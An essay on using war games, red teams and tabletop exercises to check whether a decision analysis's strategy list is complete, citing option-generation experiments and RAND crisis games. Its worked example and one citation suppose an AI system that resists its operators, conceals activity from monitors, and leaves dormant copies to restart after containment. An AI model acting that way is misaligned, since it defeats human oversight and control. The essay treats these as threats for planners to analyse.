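# War games, red teams and tabletop exercises as tests of whether a strategy list is complete

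## What it means for a list of strategies to be complete

War games, tabletop exercises and red teams are ways of trying out a plan before anyone has to rely on it. Participants play the people who would carry out the plan or oppose it, and work through what each would do. Armed forces have long used these methods, and researchers now apply them to artificial intelligence. The methods can also test a decision analysis, which ranks options by how well each is likely to turn out. An analyst starts from a strategy list, the set of options each side can choose from in the analysis, and ranks only those options. If an important option is missing, the recommendation can be wrong even when every calculation is correct. An exercise (the general word for all three methods) uses people or machines to look for options the analyst overlooked.

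### Why theorists take the list as given

Textbook decision theory begins at a point where the list already exists. Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, gives the usual prescription. Assume a set of alternative actions and a set of possible outcomes, each with a utility. The expected value of an action *a* is the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of the utility of *o* times its probability if the agent does *a*:

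EV(*a*) = Σ U(*o*) × P(*o* | *a*)

A rational agent then picks an action that no alternative beats. The outcomes have to be jointly exhaustive for the sum to make sense, but the formula works for any set of actions, including a bad set. Pollock sets aside where that set comes from.

Game theorists do the same. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) defines a strategic game as one in which each player chooses an action "from a given set". A best response is an action that does at least as well as any other in the player's set, given what the others do, so it is best only among the actions the modeller listed.

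The psychologist Charles Gettys thought it was probably a historical accident that decision theory takes the structure of a problem as given. Modern decision theory came out of economics in the 1940s, when psychologists could say little about how people structure a problem, and according to Gettys (1983), in *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes*, most later work kept to problems that were already fully structured. Even Howard Raiffa, who did much to found decision analysis as a practical craft, wanted to "duck" the question of how people come up with the structure. Decades later Colorni and Tsoukiàs surveyed the literature in *Designing alternatives in decision problems* and found that little had changed. Articles and textbooks still open with some version of "given a set A of alternatives", although in practice analysts and their clients build the set themselves, often several times.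 Colorni and Tsoukiàs point out that the best option in a set is still bad if all the options are bad.

This division of labour has some merit, since a theory of choosing need not also be a theory of inventing. *What is a decision problem?* (2023) concedes that creating a set of alternatives is far more complex than solving the problem that results. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, allows that one can ignore the question of what the options are while studying decision problems in the abstract. The question matters again when the theory has to predict or guide anyone's choices, because beliefs and desires do not determine a choice until the options are known. Nor can the theory itself correct a faulty list, because someone who fails to choose an option they never thought of has not thereby reasoned badly.

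### Two ways of missing something

Suppose a government suspects that an AI system is working against its operators, and its analysts list two responses. Halting the system is worth 40 on some agreed scale, whatever the system does. Monitoring it is worth 90 if the system complies, because a useful system stays in service, and 0 if it resists. The table adds a third response and a third move by the system, both of which the analysts overlooked.

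| | System complies | System resists | System conceals (overlooked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Monitor | 90 | 0 | −50 |
| Restrict (overlooked) | 70 | 30 | not yet valued |

At even odds of compliance and resistance, monitoring is worth 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 0 = 45, which is 5 more than halting. But the government could also restrict the system, leaving it running with much reduced access, and that is worth 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 30 = 50. The analysts had valued monitoring correctly and were right that it was better than halting, but because restricting was missing from their list, the government would have chosen an option worth 5 less.

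The choice between the two original responses can change if the analysts overlooked a move by the other side. Suppose the system could also conceal what it is doing, behaving well where the monitors look and carrying on elsewhere. If concealment has a probability of 0.2 and the other two moves 0.4 each, monitoring is worth 0.4 × 90 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−50) = 26. Halting is still worth 40, so it becomes the better choice. A smaller probability of concealment would also reverse the choice. If that probability is *q* and the other two moves are equally likely, monitoring is worth 45 − 95*q*, which drops below 40 once *q* passes about 5 per cent.

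Leaving out one of one's own options forgoes a gain, but the analysis is still correct for the options it includes. If the missing option is the adversary's, the calculated values themselves are wrong, and possibly the ranking of the listed options too, because a new column in the table adds an entry to every row, including any row added since. For example, restriction earns 28 + 12 = 40 against compliance and resistance at 0.4 each. Halting also earns exactly 40 in total, so the choice between them depends on whether restriction has a positive or negative value against a system that conceals.

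A move that one side overlooks may be one that would have helped it. In *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, Halpern and Rêgo (2007) describe a game in which player A can stop at once, for a payoff of 1, or hand the move to player B. A knows of only one reply that B could make, and it would leave A with 0, so A stops. But B has a second reply that B would be willing to make, and A would have handed over the move if A had known it was coming. Halpern and Rêgo note that the standard techniques for modelling players who lack information do not cover this case, because they assume that everyone is at least aware of all the possible moves.

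Only where interests are directly opposed can the analyst tell which way the error runs. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the value of the game to a side is the payoff that it can guarantee itself and that the opponent can hold it to:

value = max over own strategies *x* of the min over opposing strategies *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*)

The strategies here include random mixtures of actions. *Solution Set 12*, a sheet of worked answers to game theory exercises, shows that taking away one of a player's actions never raises that player's payoff, because a maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller. So adding an option of one's own cannot lower the value, and by the same reasoning about minimums, adding an option of the opponent's cannot raise it. If a list is missing only options of one's own, the value worked out from it is a lower bound on the true value, and if it is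 missing only options of the opponent's, the value is an upper bound. If it is missing some of both, the value may be too high or too low.

"Cannot lower" includes the case where nothing changes. If the table is treated as a zero-sum game, in which the system always does whatever is worst for the government, halting guarantees the government at least 40, and resistance prevents it from getting more than 40. Neither restriction nor concealment changes that figure.

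The result can fail when the players' interests are not strictly opposed. *Solution Set 12* gives a counterexample in which player 1 has one action, top, and player 2 answers with left, for a payoff of 3 each. Player 1 then gets a second action, bottom, which gives player 1 more than top whatever player 2 does. Player 2 expects player 1 to choose bottom and switches to right, which leaves player 1 with 2. The extra option hurts player 1 because player 2 reacts to it. Few real contests are purely zero-sum, so the floor and the ceiling are only a guide to which way an omission probably shifts the result.

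### Complete, and complete enough

A strategy list is complete, or exhaustive, if it leaves out no available option at a stated level of detail. Both qualifications matter.

Schwarz proposes that a list of available options should meet two conditions. Whatever the agent can bring about should follow from choosing some option on the list, and every option on the list should be within the agent's power. Schwarz also rules out double counting, so someone who can raise the left hand or the right does not have "raise a hand" as a third option. The requirement that options be within one's power is harder to meet than it looks. Pollock gives the example of choosing between a film and a book when a bus strike may make it impossible to reach the cinema. The expected value of going to the film ignores that risk because it averages only over what happens if one does go. "Halt, worth 40 whatever the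 system does" likewise ignores the chance that the halt fails. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that an adversarial system may leave dormant copies of itself on other devices and start again once containment relaxes. A careful analyst would therefore list "try to halt" and include failure among its possible outcomes.

Level of detail is how finely the list tells options apart, from broad categories down to specific actions. At the finest level no list is ever complete, because with enough ingenuity there is always another option. Pollock gives the example of turning on a light, which one can do by throwing the switch, training a dog to rub against it or wiring in a new power source. Broad categories are easier to exhaust, but some options may still not fit them. Gruetzemacher's list of government responses ranges from closer monitoring and targeted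 isolation, through cutting off networks and computing power, to shutting down the electricity supply. Most of these are ways of monitoring, restricting or halting. The list also includes sending other AI systems against the suspect one, which is hard to fit under any of the three.

Coarse categories can also combine options that have different payoffs. Osborne and Rubinstein model a children's game in which each player shows between one and five fingers and the winner depends on whether the total is odd or even. The modeller can give each player five actions or just two, odd and even, and loses nothing with two, because only whether a number is odd or even affects the result. Merging options is harmless when they have the same payoffs against everything the other side might do. A list that divides the system's moves into "appears to comply" and "resists" is arguably complete, but it puts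 genuine compliance and concealment in one category. Under monitoring, genuine compliance is worth 90 and concealment −50. An analyst who enters 90 for the whole category makes the same mistake as one who never thought of concealment.

Most decisions don't require a complete list. A list is sufficient if adding a missing option would never change the decision. The idea has a precedent in *A theory of requisite decision models*, where a model is "requisite" if its form and content are enough to solve the problem at hand. In the halt-and-monitor example, a list can be sufficient without being complete. If concealment is again left out and the system complies with probability *p*, monitoring is worth 90*p* and restriction 30 + 40*p*. Restriction then beats monitoring only when *p* is below 0.6, and it beats halting only when *p* is above 0.25. At *p* = 0.7, monitoring scores 63 and restriction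 58. A list without restriction is incomplete at both *p* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.7, but the omission changes the decision only at 0.5. Sufficiency therefore depends on the numbers as well as the options, and a sufficient list can become insufficient when the odds change.

An analyst could judge whether a list is sufficient with the test proposed for requisite models, in which the people building a model vary its assumptions and stop when no new intuitions arise. This is a reasonable point to stop the discussion, but it is weak evidence that nothing is missing. A group can run out of ideas long before it runs out of options, and experiments on omitted options suggest that people often do.

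A catch-all entry such as "all other options" makes a list complete in form without identifying what is missing. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, which is mainly about unforeseen states of the world, doubt that a catch-all covering literally everything else is coherent. To define it, the agent would need to grasp a total set of possibilities, some of which are by assumption beyond the agent's grasp. They accept a more limited catch-all that stands for whatever the agent suspects the analysis has left out. Halpern and Rêgo add something similar to a game as a "virtual" move, to which the player assigns a rough payoff, much as a chess program scores the position where its search stops.

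A catch-all move is of some use. Suppose "does something else" replaces "conceals" in the example, with its probability still 0.2 and halting still worth 40 against it. The two known moves contribute 36 to the expected value of monitoring, so monitoring is worse than halting if it is worth less than 20 against the unknown move. The government learns how bad a surprise would have to be to make halting the better choice, but not what the surprise would be. It still has to estimate the 0.2 probability, and people are poor judges of such numbers. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, found people quite insensitive to what had been left out of a diagram with an "all other problems" branch.

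### What an exercise could settle

War games, red teams and tabletop exercises are three different ways to try to identify all the strategies in the catch-all, instead of guessing at its size. In a war game, players on opposing sides make decisions that change what the others face next. For example, a team playing the government might announce that it will monitor, a second team playing the system might move its activity to unmonitored machines, and the first team must then respond. An umpire, which can be a person, a set of rules or a program, decides whether a move is allowed and what it causes. One complete play of the game is called a run.

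A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which participants respond in role to an unfolding scenario, often without a live opponent. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the research organisation RAND held on an AI crisis. For two hours, 10 to 16 people play the senior members of the US National Security Council. In the first turn they face a massive cyberattack of unknown origin, and in the second, about a week later in game time, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents are behind it. In each turn they discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs have prepared and recommend a way forward to the president. The report covers four runs with different participants.

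A red team is a group assigned to attack a plan, system or argument as an adversary would. The government in the example could give its monitoring plan to a few security specialists and ask them to get a forbidden program past it. If they succeed by hiding the program, they have found the missing column of the table. Red teams will probably turn up mostly the adversary's options, and a tabletop exercise with no opponent mostly the planners' own.

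With any of these, there are three separate questions. The first is whether anything is missing from the list. A single run can settle this if it produces an available option that the list lacks. The second is how much is missing. Estimating this takes many runs and an assumption about how the options that have come up relate to those that have not. The third is whether the list is sufficient, meaning that nothing important is missing. This concerns every unlisted option, including those that no player has ever thought of. Answering one question may help little with the others. For example, a team that proposes restriction when the odds of compliance are 0.7 has proved the list incomplete, but the government should still continue monitoring unless something else is also missing.

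## How much people leave out when they list options alone

An exercise is worth running as a check on a strategy list only if it finds options that people would miss if they just wrote a list. Researchers have measured these omissions since about 1980, mostly with students and everyday problems. The lists left out a good deal, and the people who wrote them seldom realised how much.

### Scoring one person against everyone

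Omissions are hard to measure because nobody has a complete list to compare with. Gettys's laboratory at the University of Oklahoma built a substitute from its subjects' answers. In one of its standard tasks, students played representatives to the university's parking committee and tried to list every action that might relieve the shortage of spaces, with no time limit. The experimenters combined everyone's answers, merged duplicates and arranged the result in a tree. Its broad categories were "limbs", which divided into "branches" and then into "twigs", the specific actions. In a later study, for example, "offer a writing seminar" was a twig on the branch for improving the curriculum, part of the limb for educating students and faculty.

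The researchers could then compare each person's list with the whole tree. They also had students rate the actions, to see whether each person had missed good ideas or only poor ones. The typical student listed about 11 parking actions, two or three of them good enough to consider seriously, while the pooled list contained 25 that good. Nearly two thirds of the students suggested a high-rise car park, which the student newspaper was discussing at the time. But no more than one in ten thought of any one of the other nine actions in the top ten, and only 7 per cent thought of the best one, improving the local trolley and transit systems. Gettys got much the same result with experts' ratings instead of students', and with a tree based on a statistical analysis instead of the experimenters' own sorting.

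### Complete in outline, incomplete in detail

People who know a problem well might list far more options, so undergraduates may not be the fairest test. Engelmann and Gettys (1983), in *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, therefore asked 12 psychology graduate students how their department could keep up its supply of talented and motivated graduate students, a problem they dealt with daily. The experimenters told them that a departmental committee would use their ideas, which gave them good reason to take the task seriously. Most spent about 90 minutes on it.

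Together, the students produced 392 actions, which the experimenters reduced to 180 by merging duplicates. The average student had thought of 26 of the 180, about 14 per cent. The shortest list had 11 and the longest 63, so even the most productive student missed nearly two thirds of the 180.

At the broadest level, the same students did very well. The tree had five limbs, and nine of the twelve students named at least one action on every limb. The other three missed only the limb for improving life outside the classroom. The number of branches each student covered varied much more, from 8 to 26. A person's list can therefore be nearly complete at one level of detail and far from complete at another. Naming a single action on each limb would cover all five limbs with less than 3 per cent of the actions.

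How much these omissions matter depends on whether the actions within a category are about equally good, and here they probably were not. The category for motivating students and faculty included both paying students more, which received the highest rating of all, and restricting smoking in the department. An analyst who had thought only of "motivate people" would still have most of the work to do. But ten of the twelve students named higher pay, and the best student's top ideas scored almost as well as the best ideas in the pool. A list can evidently omit most of the available actions and still include most of the valuable ones, although the students here were rating their own group's ideas.

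Engelmann and Gettys describe the pool as a lower bound on what exists, because more subjects would have added more actions. Twelve students with 26 actions each make 312 mentions, spread over 180 actions, so at least 48 of the actions must have come from only one student. Removing one student would therefore have shortened the pool by at least four actions on average, and a thirteenth student would probably have added a few. Formulas can estimate from such counts how many actions remain unseen, but no number of extra students from the same department would add an option that all of them were inclined to overlook. The true share that each student found is therefore probably below 14 per cent. However, the experimenters kept two actions separate whenever they disagreed about merging them, so the 180 may include a few duplicates, which would make the true share higher.

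These students listed about twice as many actions as undergraduates had in earlier experiments on a different problem. To test whether subject knowledge explained this, Engelmann and Gettys gave the same 12 students, and 12 undergraduates, a problem on which neither group was expert. In it, a Canadian student in Oklahoma has run out of money, and immigration rules forbid taking a job. The graduate students again did better, listing 213 actions in total to the undergraduates' 127 and covering an average of 5.0 broad categories to their 3.2. They also scored nearly twice as high on a test that asks for unusual uses of common objects. Engelmann and Gettys concluded that the advantage came mainly from a general ability to think of many different things. This evidence is only suggestive, because each group had just 12 people, and they left open how much expertise contributes. If they are right,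 an organiser who wants an exercise to produce new options should recruit some participants for inventiveness as well as others for seniority or subject knowledge.

### Running out of ideas before running out of options

Earlier experiments had shown that people who say they are finished can usually produce more if asked. In Engelmann and Gettys's experiment, the experimenter therefore asked for more when a student ran out of ideas, and ended the session only when the student ran out again. The 12 students produced 364 actions in these sessions. Over the next week they noted any further ideas in a log book, which added 28 actions, or about two each. Extra time seems to bring few really new ideas. In another of the laboratory's experiments, subjects returned to a problem after a week, and most of the ideas they added were variations on their old ones.

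Paying people did not help much either. In a second series of parking experiments, Gettys's laboratory offered one group up to a dollar for each action they listed, depending on its quality, and another group 50 cents for each action regardless of quality. The group paid for quality did about as well as an unpaid group, and the group paid for quantity did somewhat better, but people in all three groups found only two or three of the 25 or more good actions.

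The same subjects then estimated how many good actions they had missed. The median estimate was about three, but the true number was at least 22. Gettys compared the problem to high blood pressure, which patients do not notice, and suggested that people judge how many options are left by searching their memory, the same search that has just failed to find them. The second experiment with graduate students fits this explanation. They thought they had missed about four reasonable actions and the undergraduates about five, although the undergraduates' lists were much shorter. An analyst who stops when no new ideas come is making much the same judgment.

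### What people put under "all other problems"

Fischhoff and colleagues ran experiments with fault trees to measure how much people allow for what a list leaves out. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that can go wrong into branches. It lists causes rather than options, but its last branch, "all other problems", covers whatever the other branches omit.

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a study in which college students saw a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start and estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. The full tree had six named branches: battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief. Other students saw a version with three of the six removed. If they had allowed properly for the gap, they would have moved all the probability of the missing branches to the "all other problems" branch.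 The experimenters repeated part of the study with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Who, and which branches were missing | "Other" in the full tree | "Other" if all the missing probability had moved | "Other" in the shortened tree | Share that moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
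| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

People assigned most of the missing branches' probability to the branches still in the diagram. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought the car was less likely to fail at all.

Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41 per cent of the missing probability and the students only 16 per cent when the same branches were missing. However, there were only 29 mechanics across the two groups. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not fully correct for the missing branches.

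Researchers have disagreed about the cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. The first, availability, is that people fail to think of causes the diagram does not show. The second, ambiguity, is that they are unsure where a missing cause belongs and count it under one of the remaining branches. The third, credibility, is that they assume whoever drew the diagram included everything likely. To separate these, Russo and Kolzow varied the cover story's credibility and separately examined which causes people could think of themselves.

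A large part of the cause is probably that people fail to think of the missing items, not just that they find the list credible. The instructions in the original study warned subjects that the named categories probably did not cover everything. Gettys's subjects, who had no diagram to trust or misread, also badly underestimated what they had missed. The result would worry analysts less if credibility were the whole explanation, because they know how their own lists came about and have no reason to trust them blindly.

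The students' figure for "other" was roughly a third of what it should have been, and an error of that size could easily change a decision. In the example of the suspect AI system, halting was better than monitoring if the chance of concealment was above 5 per cent. An analyst who had not thought of concealment, and allowed 2 per cent for "something else" when 6 per cent was right, would wrongly choose to monitor.

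### Forgetting one's own objectives

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested whether people do better on a decision that matters to them. They studied objectives, the things a person wants a decision to achieve. Objectives affect the list of options because people can come up with options by thinking about what they want.

Their method has each person judge their own omissions, so it does not need a pool. Participants wrote down their objectives for a decision, then read a master list of about 30 and ticked every objective that mattered to them. They also marked which of the ticked items they had already written down in some form. The other ticked items were objectives they held but had not thought of.

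In one study, 28 business students who were choosing a summer internship had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder partway through and encouragement to consult other people. On average they ticked 14.8 objectives, of which they had thought of 6.8 and missed 7.9. They rated the missed objectives almost as important as those they had listed, at an average of 6.8 out of 9 against 7.4. In two studies of students who had already chosen a business school, participants also missed slightly more than half of their objectives. In one of these, 35 per cent left out the objective that they later ranked first. Bond and colleagues report the same pattern among 12 executives at a large technology company.

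Lack of effort does not seem to be the reason, because the participants who wrote the shortest lists did not recognise the most extra objectives afterwards. A more serious worry is that people will tick anything that sounds reasonable. Bond and colleagues partly checked for this by adding an invented objective, mentoring other employees, when the internship students rated importance, and it scored only 2.9. The true number of omissions may be higher, because participants were generous in matching what they had written to the master list. One counted "a multicultural and multidisciplinary group of coworkers" as the same objective as meeting senior managers. The master list was also incomplete. In the first study, participants wrote down an average of 1.8 objectives that matched nothing on it, and the experimenters added some of these to the next version.

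In a follow-up, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010), Bond, Carlson and Keeney traced the omissions to people considering too narrow a range of objectives and not thinking hard enough about each part of that range. People listed more objectives, of no lower quality, when the researchers gave them category names to think about. Warning them that important objectives were missing while challenging them to do better also helped. The parking experiments from Gettys's laboratory are consistent with this. Students could easily turn a general strategy into specific actions, but they rarely worked out the general strategy behind specific actions they were shown.

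### The baseline for an exercise

An exercise should therefore have to produce more options than several people who write lists separately and pool them. Suppose 12 people play a war game and produce 60 distinct options. That is more than twice what the average graduate student listed, but only a third of what the 12 students produced between them by working separately for about an hour and a half each. Pooling separate lists takes little effort, and Gettys reports that groups who talk together can do worse than the same number of people who work alone and have their answers combined afterwards.

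These figures may not apply directly to governments or armed forces. The tasks were small, and a government has staff, existing plans and more time, which should all reduce omissions. But its whole staff may share habits of thought, and pooling their lists would not correct for those.

More importantly, most of the problems, such as a parking shortage, involved no opponent who could respond to a plan. One of the Oklahoma experiments came a little closer to a war game. Participants listed actions that the French government might take to resolve a conflict with guerrillas, some from the government's point of view and others from the guerrillas'. The point of view made no major difference to the actions they listed. But they were only imagining the other side, and none of them had to respond to a move an opponent had actually made.

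## How opposing players bring out options that nobody listed

The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped design crisis games for the American government in the early 1960s, thought that playing against a live opponent produces ideas that no amount of private analysis can. His best-known argument for games supports a weaker conclusion than the one he drew from it.

### Schelling's impossibility argument

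Conversable Economist (2020), an economics blog, reprints the argument from Schelling's 1987 essay *The Role of War Games and Exercises* that no analyst, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". Schelling also describes more ordinary advantages of games. People learn the streets of Berlin faster in a game than by studying a map, and playing a role lets them try out policies they would not yet propose seriously. But in principle, analysts could reach these insights without a game.

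An analyst cannot list an option that would never occur to them, even given unlimited time. Because people have different blind spots, an opponent can add options that the analyst would never think of, though the two together will still miss any option that would occur to neither. An opponent can probably add something in the usual case, since even 12 graduate students from one department contributed an average of at least four actions each that none of the others had listed.

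Two players together still cannot list the options that neither would think of, and a third player can add to the list but not complete it. In Schelling's own games, the options that the two teams would think of probably overlapped a good deal. In an interview for the Boston broadcaster WGBH, Schelling recalled that the organisers fed both teams misinformation to provoke aggressive moves, and that it rarely worked. The players were mostly senior American officials, who would not do anything in a game that they thought reckless in real life, and they assumed that Soviet leaders were just as cautious. They may have been right, but if Soviet leaders would have considered something bolder, a team of cautious Americans playing the Soviet side was unlikely to think of it.

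The argument also doesn't establish Schelling's conclusion that games yield insights that analysis, reflection and discussion cannot. A colleague who writes a separate list also supplies B, and pooling lists takes much less work than running a game. Schelling's conclusion needs a reason why an opponent is better than a colleague, and he had given one in 1964.

### The exchange at RAND

In that year Schelling, Robert Levine and William Jones circulated a series of drafts inside RAND about crisis games, in which players act as leaders in an international emergency. Levine republished the drafts in 1991 as *Crisis Games 27 Years Later* because, according to A Horse of Peas' *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), the issues still seemed relevant. Levine had taken part in the games he criticised. A RAND memorandum on the games lists him among the participants and Jones among the people who ran the series.

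A Horse of Peas (2007) summarises Levine's main objections. Players who live through one plausible scenario may come to think it probable, while the possibilities they did not explore seem less real. The scenarios are "ersatz history", often far removed from present events, and the players are "ersatz people", who differ from the leaders they represent. Readers may also mistake the result for evidence, and Levine warned that somebody would probably treat it as a confirmed policy conclusion if it could be read that way.

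These are good objections to using a game for prediction, but most of them matter much less when the game is used to search for options. A move that Soviet forces could make is available to them even if the player who thought of it is nothing like a Soviet leader, and analysts can check afterwards that it is available without trusting the game. Levine's first objection still applies, though, because a new option also needs a probability, and the game can distort people's estimate of it. For example, the choice between halting and monitoring the suspect AI system depended on quite a small chance of concealment. Officials who had just lost a game to a system that hid its activity would probably raise their estimate of that chance, even if the game gave them no evidence about how likely concealment is.

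In *Proposed Game on the Berlin Situation*, Nitze (1961) invited officials to a game for the US Defense Department. According to the attached plan, a game of this sort could not predict outcomes or test policies, because it contained too many arbitrary elements and a single experience could not prove much. The teams were to explore what each side could do, not what it would do. In *Experimental Games and Bargaining Theory*, Schelling (1961) drew a similar distinction between players acting as they believe a country would act and players acting as they believe it ought to act in its own interest. The second approach suits a search for options better, because it lets players propose a good move that the real government might never make.

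Jones answered the charge of ersatz history by arguing that organisers could start a game from current news and add only future equipment. Jones expected that quarrels such as those between Israel and its neighbours, or between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus, would probably still be going on in 1970. Jones thought such games were imperfect but better than alternatives such as refighting the last war. This is a sensible defence of the scenarios' realism, but it gives less reason to expect new options, because planners have usually thought hard about disputes already in the news.

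Schelling's reply is the most important for the question of completeness. Schelling defined a game as having "at least two separate decision centers". Neither center knows the other's plans and arguments, has all of its information, or can directly observe everything it decides. Many exercises are not games by this definition, including the RAND tabletop exercise on an AI crisis, in which a single group advised the president. In exercises that do meet it, the sides can bluff, intimidate and misunderstand each other. A team that works together cannot reproduce this, because its members all know what they meant.

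Schelling compared the problem to a drawing with a hidden face. The person who drew it cannot judge how hard the face is to find, because they already know where it is, so they have to show the picture to someone else. Similarly, an analyst who lists "send a signal of restraint" cannot tell by thinking about it whether the other side will see restraint. This is a better argument for using opponents than the impossibility argument, because a colleague who has read the analyst's notes also knows what the signal is supposed to mean.

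### One turn, step by step

The plan Nitze circulated for the Berlin game is detailed enough to show where new options can come from. RAND was to run the game over a long weekend under the cover title "Conference on NATO Long Range Planning", because news of it could have been very damaging. A Red team of four would make decisions for the Soviet Union, a Blue team of four would make them for the United States, and a control team would umpire. The game took place from 8 to 11 September 1961, according to the Hoover Institution's *BERLIN CRISIS Game, 1961* (1961), less than a month after the Berlin Wall went up. The moves in the following illustration are invented, but they resemble ones Schelling recalled from games of that period.

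A turn starts with a private briefing for each team. Suppose Soviet forces have closed the road to West Berlin. The control team tells Blue how long the Western garrison can hold out, and tells Red that East German police units are stationed near the road. Because the two teams know different things, Red can consider moves that Blue would have trouble thinking of.

Each team then writes down a strategy containing its immediate moves, the moves it expects from the other side, and its response to each. Blue decides to send one company of troops up the road, with orders to keep moving and to fire only if fired upon. It expects Soviet troops either to block the road or to let the company through. Red wants to stop the company without starting a war, and neither of the moves Blue expects would achieve this. So Red parks East German police lorries across the road and withdraws its own troops, and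 Blue must now decide whether to shoot first. In this case the new option comes from a difference in aims. Blue's planners could have thought of the lorries, but they had no reason to look for a way to stop their own company without starting a war.

The written strategies also directly test each team's list. Blue has recorded which Red moves it expects, and Red has recorded what it is doing. Comparing the two papers shows that the lorries were missing from Blue's list, even if Red's players are nothing like the Soviet leadership. The comparison depends on the move being possible, which the umpire decides.

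Next, the control team works out how the two strategies interact, moves the clock forward and adds the actions of other countries. It reports to each team separately, so that each can misread the other. Blue intended a limited probe, but Red sees American troops on the road without knowing their orders, takes them for the front of a larger force, and puts its divisions on alert. Neither team chose or had planned for this situation.

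In the reply, both teams write new strategies for their new situation. Blue has to convince Moscow that the company is only a company, so it might halt the column, publish its orders or send a private message. None of these options would have made much sense before the misreading. An analyst working alone could have thought of them, but only after imagining this particular misunderstanding. The new option here may come from Blue's own players rather than their opponents. The options people think of depend on their situation, and a game can put players in situations they would never have reached at a desk.

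The debrief comes after four such sessions. The teams exchange all their papers, and Red, Blue and the control team separately judge how the crisis would have ended before everyone discusses it together. This stage probably produces few new moves, but participants learn what the other side meant and can recover options that a team considered and rejected. In the September game, both sides thought they had won, according to the historian of war games Jacquelyn Schneider in the Hoover Institution's *Wargaming*.

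Players sometimes discover things about their own side. Schelling described to WGBH a game in which American, British, French and German players tested an agreement that divided a crisis into stages and fixed the decisions for each stage in advance. After two and a half days, the players agreed that the main effect was that they argued about which stage they were in instead of what to do next. So a government that disliked a decision it had agreed to could deny that the stage had arrived. An analyst who listed only "carry out the stage two measures" and "refuse to" would have missed this option.

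The games also showed that promptness often mattered more than scale. A platoon might be enough within 24 hours, but if none was available, the same task would need a company, and after 72 hours an even larger force. Listing only "send troops" therefore combines options with quite different payoffs.

A single run follows only one of many possible sequences of moves. If two teams each had just five moves to choose from in each of four sessions, there would be (5 × 5)⁴ = 390,625 possible sequences. The written strategies cover some sequences that the teams did not play, but options that people think of only in a particular situation usually won't come up until a run reaches that situation.

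### The hotline

The hotline between Washington and Moscow is a famous example of an idea credited to a game. RAND Europe's *A focus on gaming for research* traces it to a RAND game in 1961, but the idea is older than that. The story does fit the steps above well, since players whose moves the other side has just misread would naturally want a quick way to explain themselves.

People had raised the idea of a hotline without success as early as 1958, according to Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020). *Washington-Moscow Direct Communications Link or Hotline* (2012) says Schelling proposed it that year and dates the first public Soviet suggestion to 1954. The Soviet date is less certain, because *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* describes the 1954 proposal only as one for safeguards against surprise attack.

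The strongest evidence is Schelling's article *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), published a year before the Berlin game. Schelling argued that "facilities for quick negotiation" could be extremely important if an accident put both sides on alert. One side could tell the other that an accident had happened and ask it to take no action until the situation was clear. He also praised the novel *Red Alert* for its scenes of last-minute bargaining between the two governments. So if the hotline did come up in the Berlin game, Schelling, who designed the game, already had a very similar idea before it began.

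The game might still have persuaded officials who had not taken the idea seriously, but if so, they did not act on it. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev still had to use ordinary diplomatic channels, which sometimes delayed messages by many hours. The United States formally proposed a direct link that December, the Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, and they signed an agreement in June. Miller credits the crisis for the change. Schneider reports that players from Camp David said during the crisis that the game had influenced them, so it may well have mattered in other ways.

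The hotline is therefore poor evidence that games create options, but it illustrates how long an option can exist, even in print, without entering the list leaders choose from. If a game only leads players back to a neglected idea, it has still exposed a gap in their list.

The hotline's creators meant it to calm crises, but both sides found other uses for it. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to threaten military action, and in 1971 Henry Kissinger helped draft a hotline message intended to keep up the pressure on Moscow. Adding one option to a list can create further options for both sides, which is a reason to play again after adopting an option from the first game.

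### Do opponents improve predictions?

Stories about particular games can't show whether opponents add anything, because nobody knows what the same people would have thought of without the game. Several experiments come closer, but the ones with the most striking results measured how well people predict what others will do, not how many options they find.

Kesten Green's *Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations* (2002) compared three ways of predicting what the parties to six real conflicts decided. Some people read a description and used their own judgement, game theorists applied their expertise, and other participants took opposing roles and acted the conflict out. Unaided judgement was right 28 per cent of the time, the game theorists 37 per cent and the role-players 64 per cent.

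The role-players' forecasts took many more people to produce, however. Green's 933 role-players made 158 forecasts, about one for every six people, while 290 people working without roles made 207. Having more people on each forecast might explain part of the role-players' advantage, but it seems unlikely to explain the full difference of 36 percentage points.

Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role Thinking*, asked people to forecast decisions in nine conflicts by thinking about how each party would see the situation, without acting it out. Students' forecasts were right 33 per cent of the time and those of more expert participants from a naval postgraduate school 31 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for guessing. When groups of novices acted out the same conflicts, they were right 60 per cent of the time. Imagining the other side's point of view also made little difference in the Oklahoma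 experiment on guerrillas. The benefit seems to come from interacting with someone who opposes you.

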